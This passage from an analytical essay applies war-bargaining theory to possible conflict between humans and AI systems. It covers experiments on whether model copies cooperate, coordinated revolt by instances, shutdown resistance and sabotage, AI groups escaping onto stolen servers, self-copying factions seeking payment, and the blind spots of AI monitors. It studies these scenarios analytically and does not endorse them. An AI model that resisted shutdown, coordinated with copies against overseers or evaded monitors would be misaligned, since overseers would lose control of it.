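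But a player can defect only some of the time. If b is 0.6, always defecting would yield 2.6, which is less than 3. Defecting one time in ten would yield about 3.01, because even if the other player does the same, the two will rarely defect on the same occasion. Once the calculation includes these partial switches, full cooperation is stable only if b is at least two-thirds, and full defection only if b is at most one-quarter. Between those values, each player cooperates part of the time, such as two-thirds of the time when b is 0.5.

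### Could copies revolt without talking to each other?

Kundu and colleagues also analyse the stag hunt, a game in which hunters need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Their payoffs can stand for a revolt, where an instance gets 3 if it carries on working, 5 if it revolts together with a copy, and 0 if it revolts alone. On the ordinary analysis, if neither is revolting, neither has a reason to start. On the similarity analysis, an instance can take its own decision as a sign that its copy is making the same one. It can then expect 5b from revolting, which is more than the 3 it gets from working if b is above 0.6.

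The argument weakens as the number of copies grows. If a revolt needs all n copies, and each of the others joins independently with probability b, a copy that revolts has an expected payoff of 5b<sup>n−1</sup>. For this to exceed 3, b must be above about 0.945 with ten copies and above about 0.995 with a hundred.

Kundu and colleagues prove a general limit of the same form for games in which all players have the same options and payoffs. In a similarity equilibrium with n players, a player may get less than the best common strategy would give it, by up to 1 − b<sup>n−1</sup> of the gap between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. If b is 0.9, the limit is 10 percent of the gap for two players and 65 percent for eleven.

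The assumption that the others join independently is least plausible for exact copies. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that all copies see the situation the same way and a 10 percent chance that an instance is alone in its view. Then the chance that all of them join is 90 percent, whether there are ten copies or a million. The formula may therefore understate how well copies could act together if they all faced the same situation.

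Much less follows for copies in different situations, because the definition covers only players in the same position. An instance that runs a power station and one that writes advertisements have different options and things to lose. The buyer's and seller's instances are not in the same position either.

### Nine models and a stated similarity

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason in this way. They had nine models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, telling them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They also told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent was doing the same.

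| Response as stated similarity rose | Models |
|---|---|
| From full defection to full cooperation, reached at 60–80% similarity | Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B |
| Always defected | GPT 5.4 mini |
| Cooperated most (70%) at 80% similarity, then fell back to 0% | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Mixed the two at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose | GPT-4o |

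Each figure comes from ten samples, which is enough to show that a model's behaviour changed if it defected every time at one similarity level and cooperated every time at another, but too few to measure the rates in between. If each sample were a simple choice to cooperate or defect, seven cooperations out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Claude Haiku's fall from 70 percent to zero is unlikely to be chance, but its cooperation might not peak at exactly 80 percent similarity.

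Prompt wording is a bigger source of doubt than sample size. When Kundu and colleagues named the test that produced the similarity score, Claude Haiku's cooperation rose steadily as the score increased and stayed high from 60 percent upwards. When they described the players as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma 4 cooperated only if the stated difference was zero.

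The theory does predict how several models respond to changes in the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation, which lowered the similarity above which the theory favors cooperating from 50 percent to 20 and then 10 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then began to cooperate almost every time at a stated similarity of only 10 to 30 percent. With more reasoning, Gemini also switched to cooperation more sharply in the original game, at close to the predicted 50 percent.

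Cooperation was much harder with three players. Each player can keep one point or contribute it, and the game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally. A player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets 0.5 back. If each of the other two also contributes with chance b, the expected return rises to 0.5 + b, so contributing is worthwhile when b is above 0.5, the same threshold as before. Yet of the five models that Kundu and colleagues tested on further games, only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60 percent or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

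Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50 percent similarity, the other two players contribute together only a quarter of the time. That would matter if the project needed everyone to contribute, but here each contribution helps by itself, so by their own formula the third player should have made no difference. The models seem to have had trouble applying the reasoning to a group, which counts against inferring from cooperation between two copies that thousands would act as one.

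The models were also bad at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. After reading the answers and reasoning from a difficult exam, the models rated one another as highly similar even though different models' answers often diverged.

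If AI systems cooperate with whatever they believe to be similar to themselves, the resulting group might include models from rival companies and exclude a copy that someone has described as different. Kundu and colleagues cite another experiment in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason to the same conclusion, not on whether the two were the same model.

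### How often copies agree

Stating a similarity in a prompt tests how models respond to that number. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how similar copies actually are. The study gave 16 language models 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour, and ran three versions of each task 50 times per model. One version asked only for a valid answer, another rewarded the model for giving the same answer as another player, and the third rewarded it for giving a different one. About 300 people did the same tasks.

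The measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two separate answers match. If a model names Paris 70 percent of the time and Tokyo 30 percent of the time, two copies agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. Ballestero and colleagues also found an average agreement rate of 58 percent when nothing depended on matching.

| Task | Copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
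| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Copies of one model agreed far more often than people did, and more often than different models did. They also adjusted to the reward, so the agreement was not just habit. Without communicating, many models named the number 1, the focal point that people also tend to choose, much more often when they had to match than when they could name any number.

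This similarity is a handicap when copies need to do different things. Copies of Gemma 3 27B made the same choice 92 percent of the time when matching was rewarded and 93 percent when differing was rewarded. If two copies must split two jobs without communicating, and both always pick the same job in the same situation, they will always fail, whereas choosing by coin toss would succeed half the time.

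A military campaign needs a division of labour, so copies that all make the same choice, such as attacking the same bridge, would fight poorly. Copies could divide the work by communicating, or an organiser could give each one a number and a task. Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement fell when they had models list up to a hundred answers and pick one at random, so the models could vary their choices but often didn't unless prompted. Different contexts may therefore make copies more useful to one another, while also giving them different things to do.

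Telling a model that it was playing an identical copy made little difference. On average, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the game rewarded matching choices and fell by 2 points when it rewarded different ones, and neither change was statistically significant. The models did discuss copies and choosing at random more in their written reasoning. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved significantly at making different choices, but they had been worse at it before.

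An earlier experiment, *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), also found no simple effect. Models played a repeated game in which they chose how many of ten points to put in a common pot each round and kept the rest. In the first two studies, each model faced a different model, but in some games Long and Teplica told it that it was playing against itself. With one set of prompts, this usually made models contribute less if their instructions put the common good first, and more if their instructions put their own payoff first. The difference was up to 4 points.

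Long and Teplica then ran games between four real instances of the same model, all with the same instructions. Telling the instances that they were playing themselves did not reliably make them contribute more. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's contributions by up to about 2.5 points when the model was told to serve the group, but made no significant difference when it was told to serve itself. Among self-interested instances, it lowered Llama 4 Maverick's contributions and raised Qwen3's. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly.

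### The same choice without a shared aim

The Llama games also show that copies of a model can converge on the same choice and all do worse than if they had cooperated. With neutral instructions, the four instances had almost stopped contributing by the end. Each would have received 16 points in a round if all four had put in 10, compared with 10 if none had.

GPT 5.4 mini reached a similar result in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues. When told that the other player was 100 percent similar, it reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other player did, and that the other player would reach the same conclusion. Two copies reasoning this way would both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

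Even the models that cooperated did not appear to do so for the other player's sake. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons the players gave. Getting the most points for themselves was an important reason at every level of similarity. As similarity rose, the players argued steadily more often that similar players would decide alike. They rarely expressed concern for their combined payoff.

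The payoffs also help separate a shared aim from correlation between the players' choices. In the basic game, the two players' points add up to 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. A player that valued the other's points as much as its own would always cooperate, even if it didn't expect the other to copy it, because cooperating adds one point to the total whatever the other does. The six models that cooperated at high similarity defected when the stated similarity was zero, so they were relying on the correlation.

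They were also instructed to maximise their own points, so the experiment cannot show what they would do without those instructions. But most instances of an AI system work under instructions from a user or an operator, and these can set copies against each other, as they do in the house sale.

Copies that make correlated choices only partly fit the bargaining model's assumption of a single decision-maker. If copies in the same position respond alike, humans can test an offer on a few instances and predict how the rest will respond. But the bargaining model also assumes that whoever decides for a party bears the party's losses. A threat to shut down a thousand other copies will deter an instance only if it cares what happens to them, or if their loss would interfere with its own task. One instance's acceptance also doesn't commit the others, which affects which deals are possible.

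Humans could also mistake correlated behaviour for coordination. If a software update led every instance of a model to refuse a certain kind of order at the same time, the refusals would look like a labour strike from outside. A government might then conclude that it faced an organised opponent and attack, when correcting the update would have solved the problem.

### Superorganisms

The argument that copies would act as a single party predates today's language models. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Anyone with enough computing power could copy such an emulation as often as they liked. Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared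 aims.

The main advantage of a superorganism is productivity. The group could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also test different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Its members would consent to these practices, which emulations that cared about their own survival would resist. In a market where wages had fallen to the cost of computing, even a small advantage could let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

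Deletion would also keep the members loyal. Copies start with the same motives, which may diverge as their experiences differ. Shulman suggests that a superorganism could test a saved state thoroughly, staff an army or a police force with copies of it, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its values had time to change. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument from emulations to intelligent software in general.

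A side with this kind of unity would have less to lose from war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. That loss would be a disaster for a society of individuals who each want to live, but for a superorganism that could soon rebuild with captured resources, it would be little worse than the routine deletion of copies.

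A lower cost of war also narrows the bargaining range. In Fearon's version of the model, the range is 0.4 wide if war costs each side 0.2. If the AI side can replace its losses so easily that war costs it only 0.02, the range shrinks to 0.22. Both sides still prefer some deals to war, but there are fewer of them, and a smaller error about who would win could lead to an offer that the AI side refuses.

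Shulman also thinks superorganisms could make treaties easier to enforce. Two rival states could send joint inspection teams of copies from each side, restrict what the inspectors could report, and regularly reset them to a saved version so that they carried no secrets home. Being able to produce copies with known and stable motives would then help with commitment problems, though humans would need trustworthy inspectors of their own.

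Language models already partly fit Shulman's description. Every instance of a model starts from the same weights, and developers routinely end instances without asking for consent. But a saved emulation contains a whole person's motives, whereas much of what a language model pursues comes from its context. Trhlik and colleagues found that even changing the writing task altered how models traded one outcome for another. Fresh copies of the same weights will therefore not have the same aims unless someone also controls what they read and their instructions.

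The selection pressure also differs. Shulman's emulations compete for wages to fund more copies of themselves. Today developers decide which models to run, and they have reason to prefer models that serve paying customers over those that serve other copies. A willingness to accept deletion could spread under either kind of selection, but it need not come with loyalty to a group. It might also depend on what a model takes itself to be, since a copy that identified only with its own run would have more reason to resist deletion.

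### Services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI need not be a single agent. It could instead be a large collection of AI services, each built for a limited task, that together can do anything a superintelligent agent could do. Drexler is arguing against a view, which he describes elsewhere, in which one dominant agent makes and carries out its own plans, with goals that by default include seeking power.

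On this view, the collection is not one rational actor, even if every service in it is rational. There is no standard way to combine the services' aims into one. Some services will compete for the same work, and others will have the job of finding faults in their rivals' proposals. Drexler adds that some components could be fixed functions, which cannot negotiate or adapt to another system's purposes and so cannot join a conspiracy that requires either.

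Drexler's most direct objection to the unitary model is that treating several agents as a single entity removes people's choice to talk to one of them or to its competitor. In a war-bargaining model, this would rule out humans hiring one AI system to check another's promises, or offering one of them a separate deal.

Drexler also expects efficiency to keep systems specialised, because unneeded abilities cost money. An efficient translation system, for example, should not be able to plan routes. Contrary to this prediction, a single language model can now translate, plan routes and write software, and developers find it cheaper to adapt one general model than to build a separate one for every task.

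The argument about structure holds up better than the argument about specialisation. A general model can still do a limited job with limited information, and a company can still have one instance check another. But if the checker is a copy of the system it checks, the two may share blind spots. The agreement rates that Ballestero and colleagues measured suggest that using different models would help but would not make them fully independent. Drexler's competing services need some variety in their weights as well as their instructions.

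In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler restates the idea as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." That describes one way to use AI, and people may choose another. Drexler accepted in 2019 that developers could combine services into a unitary agent, and that evolutionary pressures might produce dangerous agents nobody intended. Shulman's superorganisms would be an example of such unintended agents.

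How people deploy a model may therefore matter more than whether the instances share weights. An operator who gives ten thousand copies one goal, a common memory and a plan that assigns each a task has built something close to a single party. This isn't true of a company that rents the same weights to ten thousand customers, because the instances then work for people who want different things. Those instances could still act together if they all faced the same choice at once, for example after learning that the developer was about to shut the model down. Each would then have reason to expect the others to be weighing the same decision, but whether it resisted the shutdown would still depend on what it stood to lose.

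## What happens to a bargain when a party has several parts?

When a company rents one model to thousands of customers, the result is closer to a composite party than to a single AI party or thousands of unrelated ones. A composite party is a side in a conflict made of parts that can act or refuse separately. Most rebel movements and many governments are also composite, so political scientists have had to ask how this affects bargaining. They have mostly kept the bargaining model. As Lake and Wan describe, many have looked for the rational actor at a lower level, among leaders, their advisers and the public.

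### Veto players

Suppose humans will concede up to 0.6 of the prize to avoid a war that would destroy 0.2 of it. The AI side has two factions, and either can keep fighting without the other. One faction thinks the AI side has an even chance of winning, so it will accept any deal that gives the AI side at least 0.4. The other puts the chance at about 81 percent and will accept no less than 0.65. No division satisfies everyone. A single decision-maker who averaged the two demands would have settled for 0.525, which is less than the 0.6 humans would concede.

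The optimistic faction is a veto player, a part of a composite party that can keep the conflict going by refusing a deal. A deal has to satisfy the most demanding veto player, so each additional veto player either narrows the bargaining range or leaves it unchanged.

In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, David Cunningham (2006) uses the number of veto players to explain why some civil wars end within days and others last for decades. He argues that extra veto players prolong a war because fewer deals are acceptable to all of them, information problems get worse, alliances shift, and each player has an incentive to hold out.

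A small example shows how the information problem grows. Humans make one offer, knowing only that each faction's minimum demand is between 0.3 and 0.6, with every value equally likely and each demand independent of the others. War gives humans 0.4. An offer of 0.6 would always succeed but would also leave them with 0.4, so they offer less and accept some risk of rejection.

| Factions that must accept | Humans' best offer | Chance of war |
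|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 59% |

Humans concede more as the number of factions grows, and war still becomes more likely.

Holding out makes agreement harder even when every faction has complete information. If peace saves 0.2 of the prize and three of four factions have signed, the fourth can demand nearly all of that saving, which would be lost if it refused. Every faction therefore wants to sign last. A faction can also change sides during the talks, which alters everyone's odds of winning and can make a draft agreement obsolete.

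*Barriers to Peace in Civil War*, Cunningham's later book, covers more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. A war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two, according to the summary of one chapter, *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2012). Wars with more veto players also kill more people and lead to shorter periods of peace. Cunningham argues that well-designed peace processes can still end these wars.

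These results are about how long wars last. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2013) studied how they start. She found that more divided self-determination movements were much more likely to end up in a civil war, and she concludes that the unitary assumption has "severely limited" the understanding of these disputes.

Conflict also divides movements, which may explain some of the correlation. Seymour, Bakke and Cunningham (2016), in *E pluribus unum, ex uno plures*, found that repression, concessions and the turn to violence all help explain why movements split. *One for All* (2023) examined armed groups that fought their governments between 1946 and 2008, and found that massive state violence against a group's civilian supporters raised the risk that the group would fragment. A war would therefore probably change the number of veto players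 on the AI side, and humans who attacked one AI group could end up negotiating with several.

The number of instances is a poor guide to the number of veto players. An instance on a company's servers can refuse an order, but it can't continue a conflict after the company switches it off. A group of instances with its own hardware, money and power supply could. Ten million instances might therefore include no veto players, even though a few hundred on stolen servers might amount to one. Models whose weights anyone can download are the most likely source of new veto players, since no single company can shut down every instance.

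### Three parties and one rule

Extra parties can cause a war even if nobody is too optimistic. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, models three states that each want a policy set at a different point, where the winner of a war chooses the policy. All three know one another's strength, aims and costs, and any agreement they reach will hold. These conditions guarantee that a peaceful deal exists between two parties, but not among three.

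For example, suppose the dispute is over how freely AI systems may copy themselves, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (without limit). Humans want 0, and a permissive AI group wants 1. The two sides are equally strong, and fighting costs each of them 0.1 on the same scale. Both expect a war to set the rule at 0.5 on average, so humans would accept any rule up to 0.6, and the permissive group would accept any rule from 0.4 upwards. They can therefore settle on any rule between 0.4 and 0.6.

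If an equally strong moderate AI group that wants 0.5 is added, humans could fight the moderates instead. That war would set the rule at 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 0.25, so humans would refuse any rule above 0.35. By the same reasoning, the permissive group would refuse any rule below 0.65. Adding a party in the middle therefore removes every compromise that both humans and the permissive group would accept.

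This arithmetic assumes that the third party stays out of the fight. In Gallop's full game, the third party can join, and that threat sometimes deters an attack, but war can still break out.

Gallop also reports that militarised disputes between two states become wars about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for disputes among three states and 15 percent for all disputes among more than two. The gap probably overstates how much a third party raises the risk of war, because the most serious disputes are the ones that draw other states in.

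The result depends on the parties having to live under one policy. If each party can instead keep its own share of what they are dividing, Gallop finds that a peaceful division always exists, given the same full information and binding agreements. Humans and several AI groups might therefore find it easier to divide computing power than to agree on one rule for self-copying. In the earlier example, with demands of 0.4 and 0.65, bargaining fails because the two factions disagree about who would win. Evidence that lowered the optimistic faction's estimate below 75 percent would lower its demand below 0.6 and make a deal possible again.

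### Leaders who don't pay the costs

Fearon set aside the case in which a leader decides on war while others bear its losses. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, measure how far such a leader's incentives differ from the country's. A leader's political bias, B, is the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. An unbiased leader has a B of 1. A general who would take 30 percent of the spoils but owns 10 percent of the country's wealth has a B of 3.

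Fighting costs a country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's. If p is the country's chance of winning, its leader wants war when

B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own wealth).

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, C is 0.1 and G is 0.4. Each country expects to gain 20 from a war and lose 30. A leader wants to fight if 20B is more than 30, that is, if B is above 1.5.

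The other country can try to buy peace. War would cost it 10 on average, so an unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with a B of 3 values the war at 60 − 30 = 30. This leader takes the same outsized share of any payment, so a payment of 10 is also worth 30 and is just enough to prevent war. If both leaders have a B of 3, both want war, and no payment can prevent it. Nobody in this model is misinformed or worried about a broken promise, and two unbiased leaders would never fight under these conditions.

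A country may even prefer a biased leader, because a credible threat of war brings in the payment of 10. This is risky because circumstances can change after the country makes its choice. If the winner could take 0.6 of the loser's wealth instead of 0.4, the same leader would value war at 90 − 40 = 50. The rival would still pay only 10, which the leader would value at 30, so the countries would fight. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends the model to a leader who stays in office for a long time, finds that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay, so a few years of peace under such a leader are weak evidence of safety.

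A company or government could make the same gamble by training an AI negotiator to give gains more weight than losses. The system might then win better terms from a cautious opponent. But if both sides did this, they could end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

The model also applies to an instance that stops running before the losses occur. Suppose an instance sabotages a shutdown to finish its task. It benefits at once, but the retaliation, such as tighter controls on every copy, comes after it has stopped running. With the numbers above, an instance that bore none of the losses would require a payment worth 20 to hold back, and an unbiased opponent would pay only 10.

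If the costs come before the benefits, as when seizing a data centre would bring benefits only over months or years, an instance that will end within the hour has a bias close to zero. Like the short-sighted AI in the two-period example, it has little reason to attack. Short-lived instances are therefore more likely to cause quick, local damage than to join a long campaign.

Often the biased decision-maker would be human, such as a developer or a government that directs an AI system and leaves others with most of the losses. The AI system's own preferences then matter little, so making the decision-maker bear more of the losses would work better than offering the AI system concessions. If a developer takes 30 percent of the gains and bears 10 percent of the losses, a liability rule that doubled its share of the losses would cut its B from 3 to 1.5, the point at which it stops preferring war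 in the example. This is the most direct way to apply the result to AI, because it requires no assumptions about what AI systems want.

### Lessons from the Iraq War

Lake counted domestic interests among the causes of the United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003, but doubted that they could explain it on their own. Wüest (2016) sets out the reasoning in *Commitment Problems*, a set of seminar slides on Lake's article. Interest groups could remove the bargaining range only if their gains offset the two sides' combined costs of war. Oil companies and defence contractors gained far too little to offset what the war cost the country, which Lake put at more than $3 trillion.

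This argument works only if a government counts everyone's losses equally. Suppose contractors gain 10 from a war and everyone else loses 100, so the country as a whole loses 90. If contractors have 95 percent of the influence over the decision, the government acts as if the war were worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. According to Wüest, Lake suggests weighting by political influence as a possible extension of the theory, which would make his account largely agree with Jackson and Morelli's.

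*Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* describes how Saddam Hussein's signals reached several audiences at once. He had got rid of his chemical and biological weapons, and proving it might have saved him. But the proof would also have shown Iran, Israel and his opponents at home that he was weak. He kept his position ambiguous to deter them, and this ambiguity helped convince the United States that he was hiding something. A model with two parties can't represent this choice, because each signal in it reaches only one opponent.

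Debs and Monteiro (2013) reply in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than ten years before the invasion, so addressing several audiences cannot be the fundamental cause of the war. In their account, the United States feared that it would fail to notice an Iraqi nuclear programme in time, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it less willing to take that risk. They add that rational-choice theorists already have models with several audiences and need not abandon their framework.

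They are right about the timing, but a constant condition can still determine how a crisis ends. Once the United States had become less tolerant of uncertainty, Saddam's other audiences gave him a reason to maintain that uncertainty.

AI systems could face the same difficulty. If a group of AI systems let humans inspect its code and hardware to prove that it could not attack, it might also show rival AI groups that it could not defend itself. A government that accepted limits on its power to shut down AI systems might worry about what a rival state would conclude. Private inspections would help if the inspectors kept the results secret.

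Lake also faults bargaining theory for ignoring what happens after victory. The Bush administration assumed that governing Iraq would cost it very little, and Wüest's summary calls this the largest American failure in the bargaining process. If humans defeated AI systems that ran power grids, hospitals or banks, they would have to run those services without the AI. Leaders who left that difficulty out of the two-period calculation might launch a preventive attack when they would do better to wait.

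### Spoilers

Even a deal that suits most people on both sides can fail because a few people attack it. In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) argue that extremist violence during peace talks is a deliberate strategy that exploits moderates' uncertainty about whether to trust their counterparts on the other side. In their model, which they discuss in connection with the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side believes that the moderates are strong. Failing to stop an attack makes moderates look insincere if they could have stopped it, but reveals much less about their intentions if they are weak.

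The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans think there is a 70 percent chance that an AI group wants peace. An insincere group would let an attack by its extremists go ahead 90 percent of the time. A sincere group would fail to stop one 20 percent of the time if it is strong and 80 percent of the time if it is weak.

After an attack, the chance that a strong group is sincere falls to

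(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 34 percent.

For a weak group, the same calculation gives 67 percent. If humans must be at least 50 percent confident in the group to continue the talks, the attack ends talks with a strong group but has little effect on talks with a weak one.

If a group is known to be too weak to stop attacks by systems it doesn't control, the other side has less reason to treat an attack as a sign of bad faith. But the same weakness makes a deal with the group less valuable, since the group can't deliver peace. The group does best to state precisely which systems it controls and promise nothing about the others.

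Spoilers could do more harm to a deal with AI than to one between human groups. When a human extremist attacks, the moderates can say they are different people with different aims. That defence is weaker if the attacker runs on the same weights as the systems that signed the deal, because copies of one model often choose alike. The attack would then count as evidence about the signatories' intentions as well as their control over extremists. Humans might draw this conclusion too quickly, because the attacking instance may have had very different instructions. Someone who wanted the talks to fail could even download a model's weights and instruct an instance to attack.

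Humans can be spoilers too. If a militant group bombed a data centre during negotiations, AI systems that thought the government could have prevented the attack might conclude that it had chosen to allow it. Reliable records of who ran an instance, and with what instructions, would make both kinds of sabotage less effective.

### Three ways to be divided

Counting factions gives only a rough idea of how divided a side is. Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour (2012), in *A Plague of Initials*, describe fragmentation by the number of organisations in a movement, the strength of the institutions that link them, and how evenly power is spread among them. They expect fighting within the movement to be most likely when there are many organisations of similar strength with weak institutions linking them.

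In Darfur, in western Sudan, two organisations led the rebellion when it began in 2003, and clashes between them stayed limited. Both broke up in 2005 and 2006, partly over a peace settlement, and fighting among the splinter groups spread across the region. In Chechnya, rival nationalist groups shared a national congress in 1990 and 1991 and hardly fought each other. Infighting came after their leader dissolved the parliament in 1993. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers set out in 1986 to destroy the other Tamil organisations, and by the end of the decade their dominance had reduced the infighting.

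Bakke and colleagues illustrate their hypotheses with cases they knew well, and say that these cases do not test the hypotheses. The framework is still useful for AI because it includes a rule for counting organisations. An organisation is separate only if it has its own leadership and recognises no higher command. Instances that all follow one operator's orders therefore count as one organisation, and a group that has escaped the operator's control counts as another.

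The other two dimensions also have counterparts. Common protocols for monitoring and settling disputes would serve as institutions, and control over computing power would make up much of each group's strength. An AI side with many groups but strong common rules might be able to keep a settlement. One dominant group could also enforce a deal on the rest, but humans would then face a more powerful opponent.

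Infighting could weaken the AI side, but rival AI groups would be fighting over data centres, networks and power supplies that humans also use. Bakke and colleagues note that infighting redirects violence towards the community that a movement claims to represent. In an AI conflict, human bystanders could suffer most of the damage.

### Twenty deployments

A composite party can also break an agreement without any faction deciding to oppose it, simply because each part might fail. Suppose a company has deployed a model in twenty places under an agreement with the government, and each deployment has a 2 percent chance of breaking the agreement in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one breaks it is

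1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> = 33 percent.

If the risks are perfectly correlated, as they might be for exact copies in the same situation, the chance of any breach in a given year is 2 percent, but a breach would involve all twenty parts at once. The average number of breaches is 0.4 a year whether or not the risks are correlated.

Whether independent or correlated risks are worse for humans depends on what a single breach does. If any breach would restart the war, independent risks are much worse, because the agreement would have a 33 percent chance of collapsing each year instead of 2 percent. The chance of collapse within ten years would be about 98 percent with independent risks and 18 percent with correlated ones.

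If humans can contain a few breaches but not many, correlation is worse. Suppose they can handle up to three in a year. Independent breaches would exceed that limit in about 0.06 percent of years, while correlated breaches would exceed it in 2 percent, more than thirty times as often. Correlation also raises average damage if twenty simultaneous breaches do more than twenty times the harm of one. That seems likely for systems that run essential services, because the working deployments could cover for one that failed, but none would be left if all twenty failed.

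Real deployments would probably fall between systems that fail independently and systems that all fail together. If each of 20 AI systems has a 1 percent chance per year of breaking the agreement for its own reasons, and there is also a 1 percent chance per year that a common cause, such as a faulty update, makes all of them break it, then at least one system breaks the agreement in about 19 percent of years and all of them do in about 1 percent. Humans would have to prepare for both isolated and total breaches.

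If breaches are independent, the first can serve as a warning, and humans can find out what went wrong and correct the other nineteen. A correlated breach may give no warning, and years of perfect compliance would do little to rule it out. With a 2 percent yearly risk, the chance of ten years without a breach is 82 percent.

The terms of the agreement can make independent breaches less dangerous. If a breach leads to penalties for the deployment responsible but leaves the rest of the deal in force, a single deployment is no longer a veto player. An agreement that tolerated up to three breaches a year would almost never collapse from independent failures. But a hostile system could use the allowance to cheat three times a year without consequences, so even tolerated breaches would need investigation.

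### Dividing an opponent

The divisions discussed so far mostly make peace harder, but division can also help the other side. Bakke and colleagues note that persuading factions to change sides has become central to fighting insurgencies. In Sri Lanka, a commander known as Colonel Karuna broke with the Tamil Tigers, which split their forces between north and east. The Tigers lost the east in 2007 and the war in 2009.

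Humans could do something similar with the two factions that want 0.4 and 0.65. Suppose the factions are equally strong, and together they match the humans. If humans fight both, they expect 0.4. Instead, they could give the moderate faction 0.2, which is its half of the 0.4 that it expects the AI side to get from war, and fight only the optimists for the remaining 0.8. Humans would then be twice as strong as their opponent. With a two-thirds chance of winning, and a war that destroys a fifth of what is left, they could expect

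2/3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.43.

If the moderates fought on the humans' side, the humans' odds of winning would rise to three in four and their expected share to 0.48. The optimists might also reconsider once they were alone. If they judged their odds realistically, they would expect only about 0.21 from fighting, so humans could offer them 0.25 and keep 0.55 without a war.

It is less certain that the AI factions would stay apart. Jackson and Morelli find that countries have no reason to form alliances when extra strength has little effect on who wins, but may have strong reasons when it has a large effect. AI factions might therefore join forces in the conflicts where humans would gain most from dividing them.

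Humans could also use some AI systems to monitor others, as Drexler's picture of competing services suggests. If two monitors each miss 20 percent of violations and their errors are independent, both would miss only 4 percent. Two copies with the same blind spots would still miss 20 percent. Independence is therefore an advantage among the systems that monitor an agreement, even though it makes an agreement with many deployments fragile.

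Buying off one faction may encourage others to form. Seymour and colleagues list accommodating a movement's demands among the factors that lead it to split. The problem could be worse with AI, because a group of AI systems could copy itself, declare the copies a separate faction and ask for a second payment. Human rebels have to recruit and arm new members before a splinter group is worth paying. Humans could avoid rewarding such splits by basing each payment on the computing power a faction gives up or places under inspection, since splitting does not create more computing power.

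## Can a bargain outlast the model version that made it?

A settlement with several AI groups fails if one veto player breaks it. It can also fail if a group that signed it no longer exists when later payments fall due. A commitment needs a party that will still exist to keep it and that would lose something by breaking it.

Unlike most states, model versions often don't last long enough to carry out a bargain. According to AI Central's 2026 newsletter article *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic released seven models in its Opus line between May 2025 and July 2026, and guarantees sixty days' notice before it withdraws one. A developer can also retrain a model and keep its name, which leaves it unclear whether the other side is still dealing with the same party.

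The prospect of replacement can make a deal worth less to an AI. In the earlier example, a steady share of 0.5 per period was worth 5 to a party with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the developer has a 50 percent chance of replacing the AI in each period, and the AI places no value on anything afterwards. Its effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the same share is worth about 0.91. If the AI counts its successor as itself, the share is still worth 5.

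### What does the AI lose when a checkpoint is deleted?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Deleting the last copy is a total loss to an AI that counts those weights as itself, but may be no loss to one that identifies with its whole model family or with the goal it pursues. The disagreement point is therefore undefined until someone settles what the AI counts as itself.

For example, suppose the two sides are evenly matched, war would destroy 0.2 of the prize, and humans will concede up to 0.6. The AI also values its own survival at 0.4 on the same scale. If humans win, they delete the checkpoint but go on developing the series.

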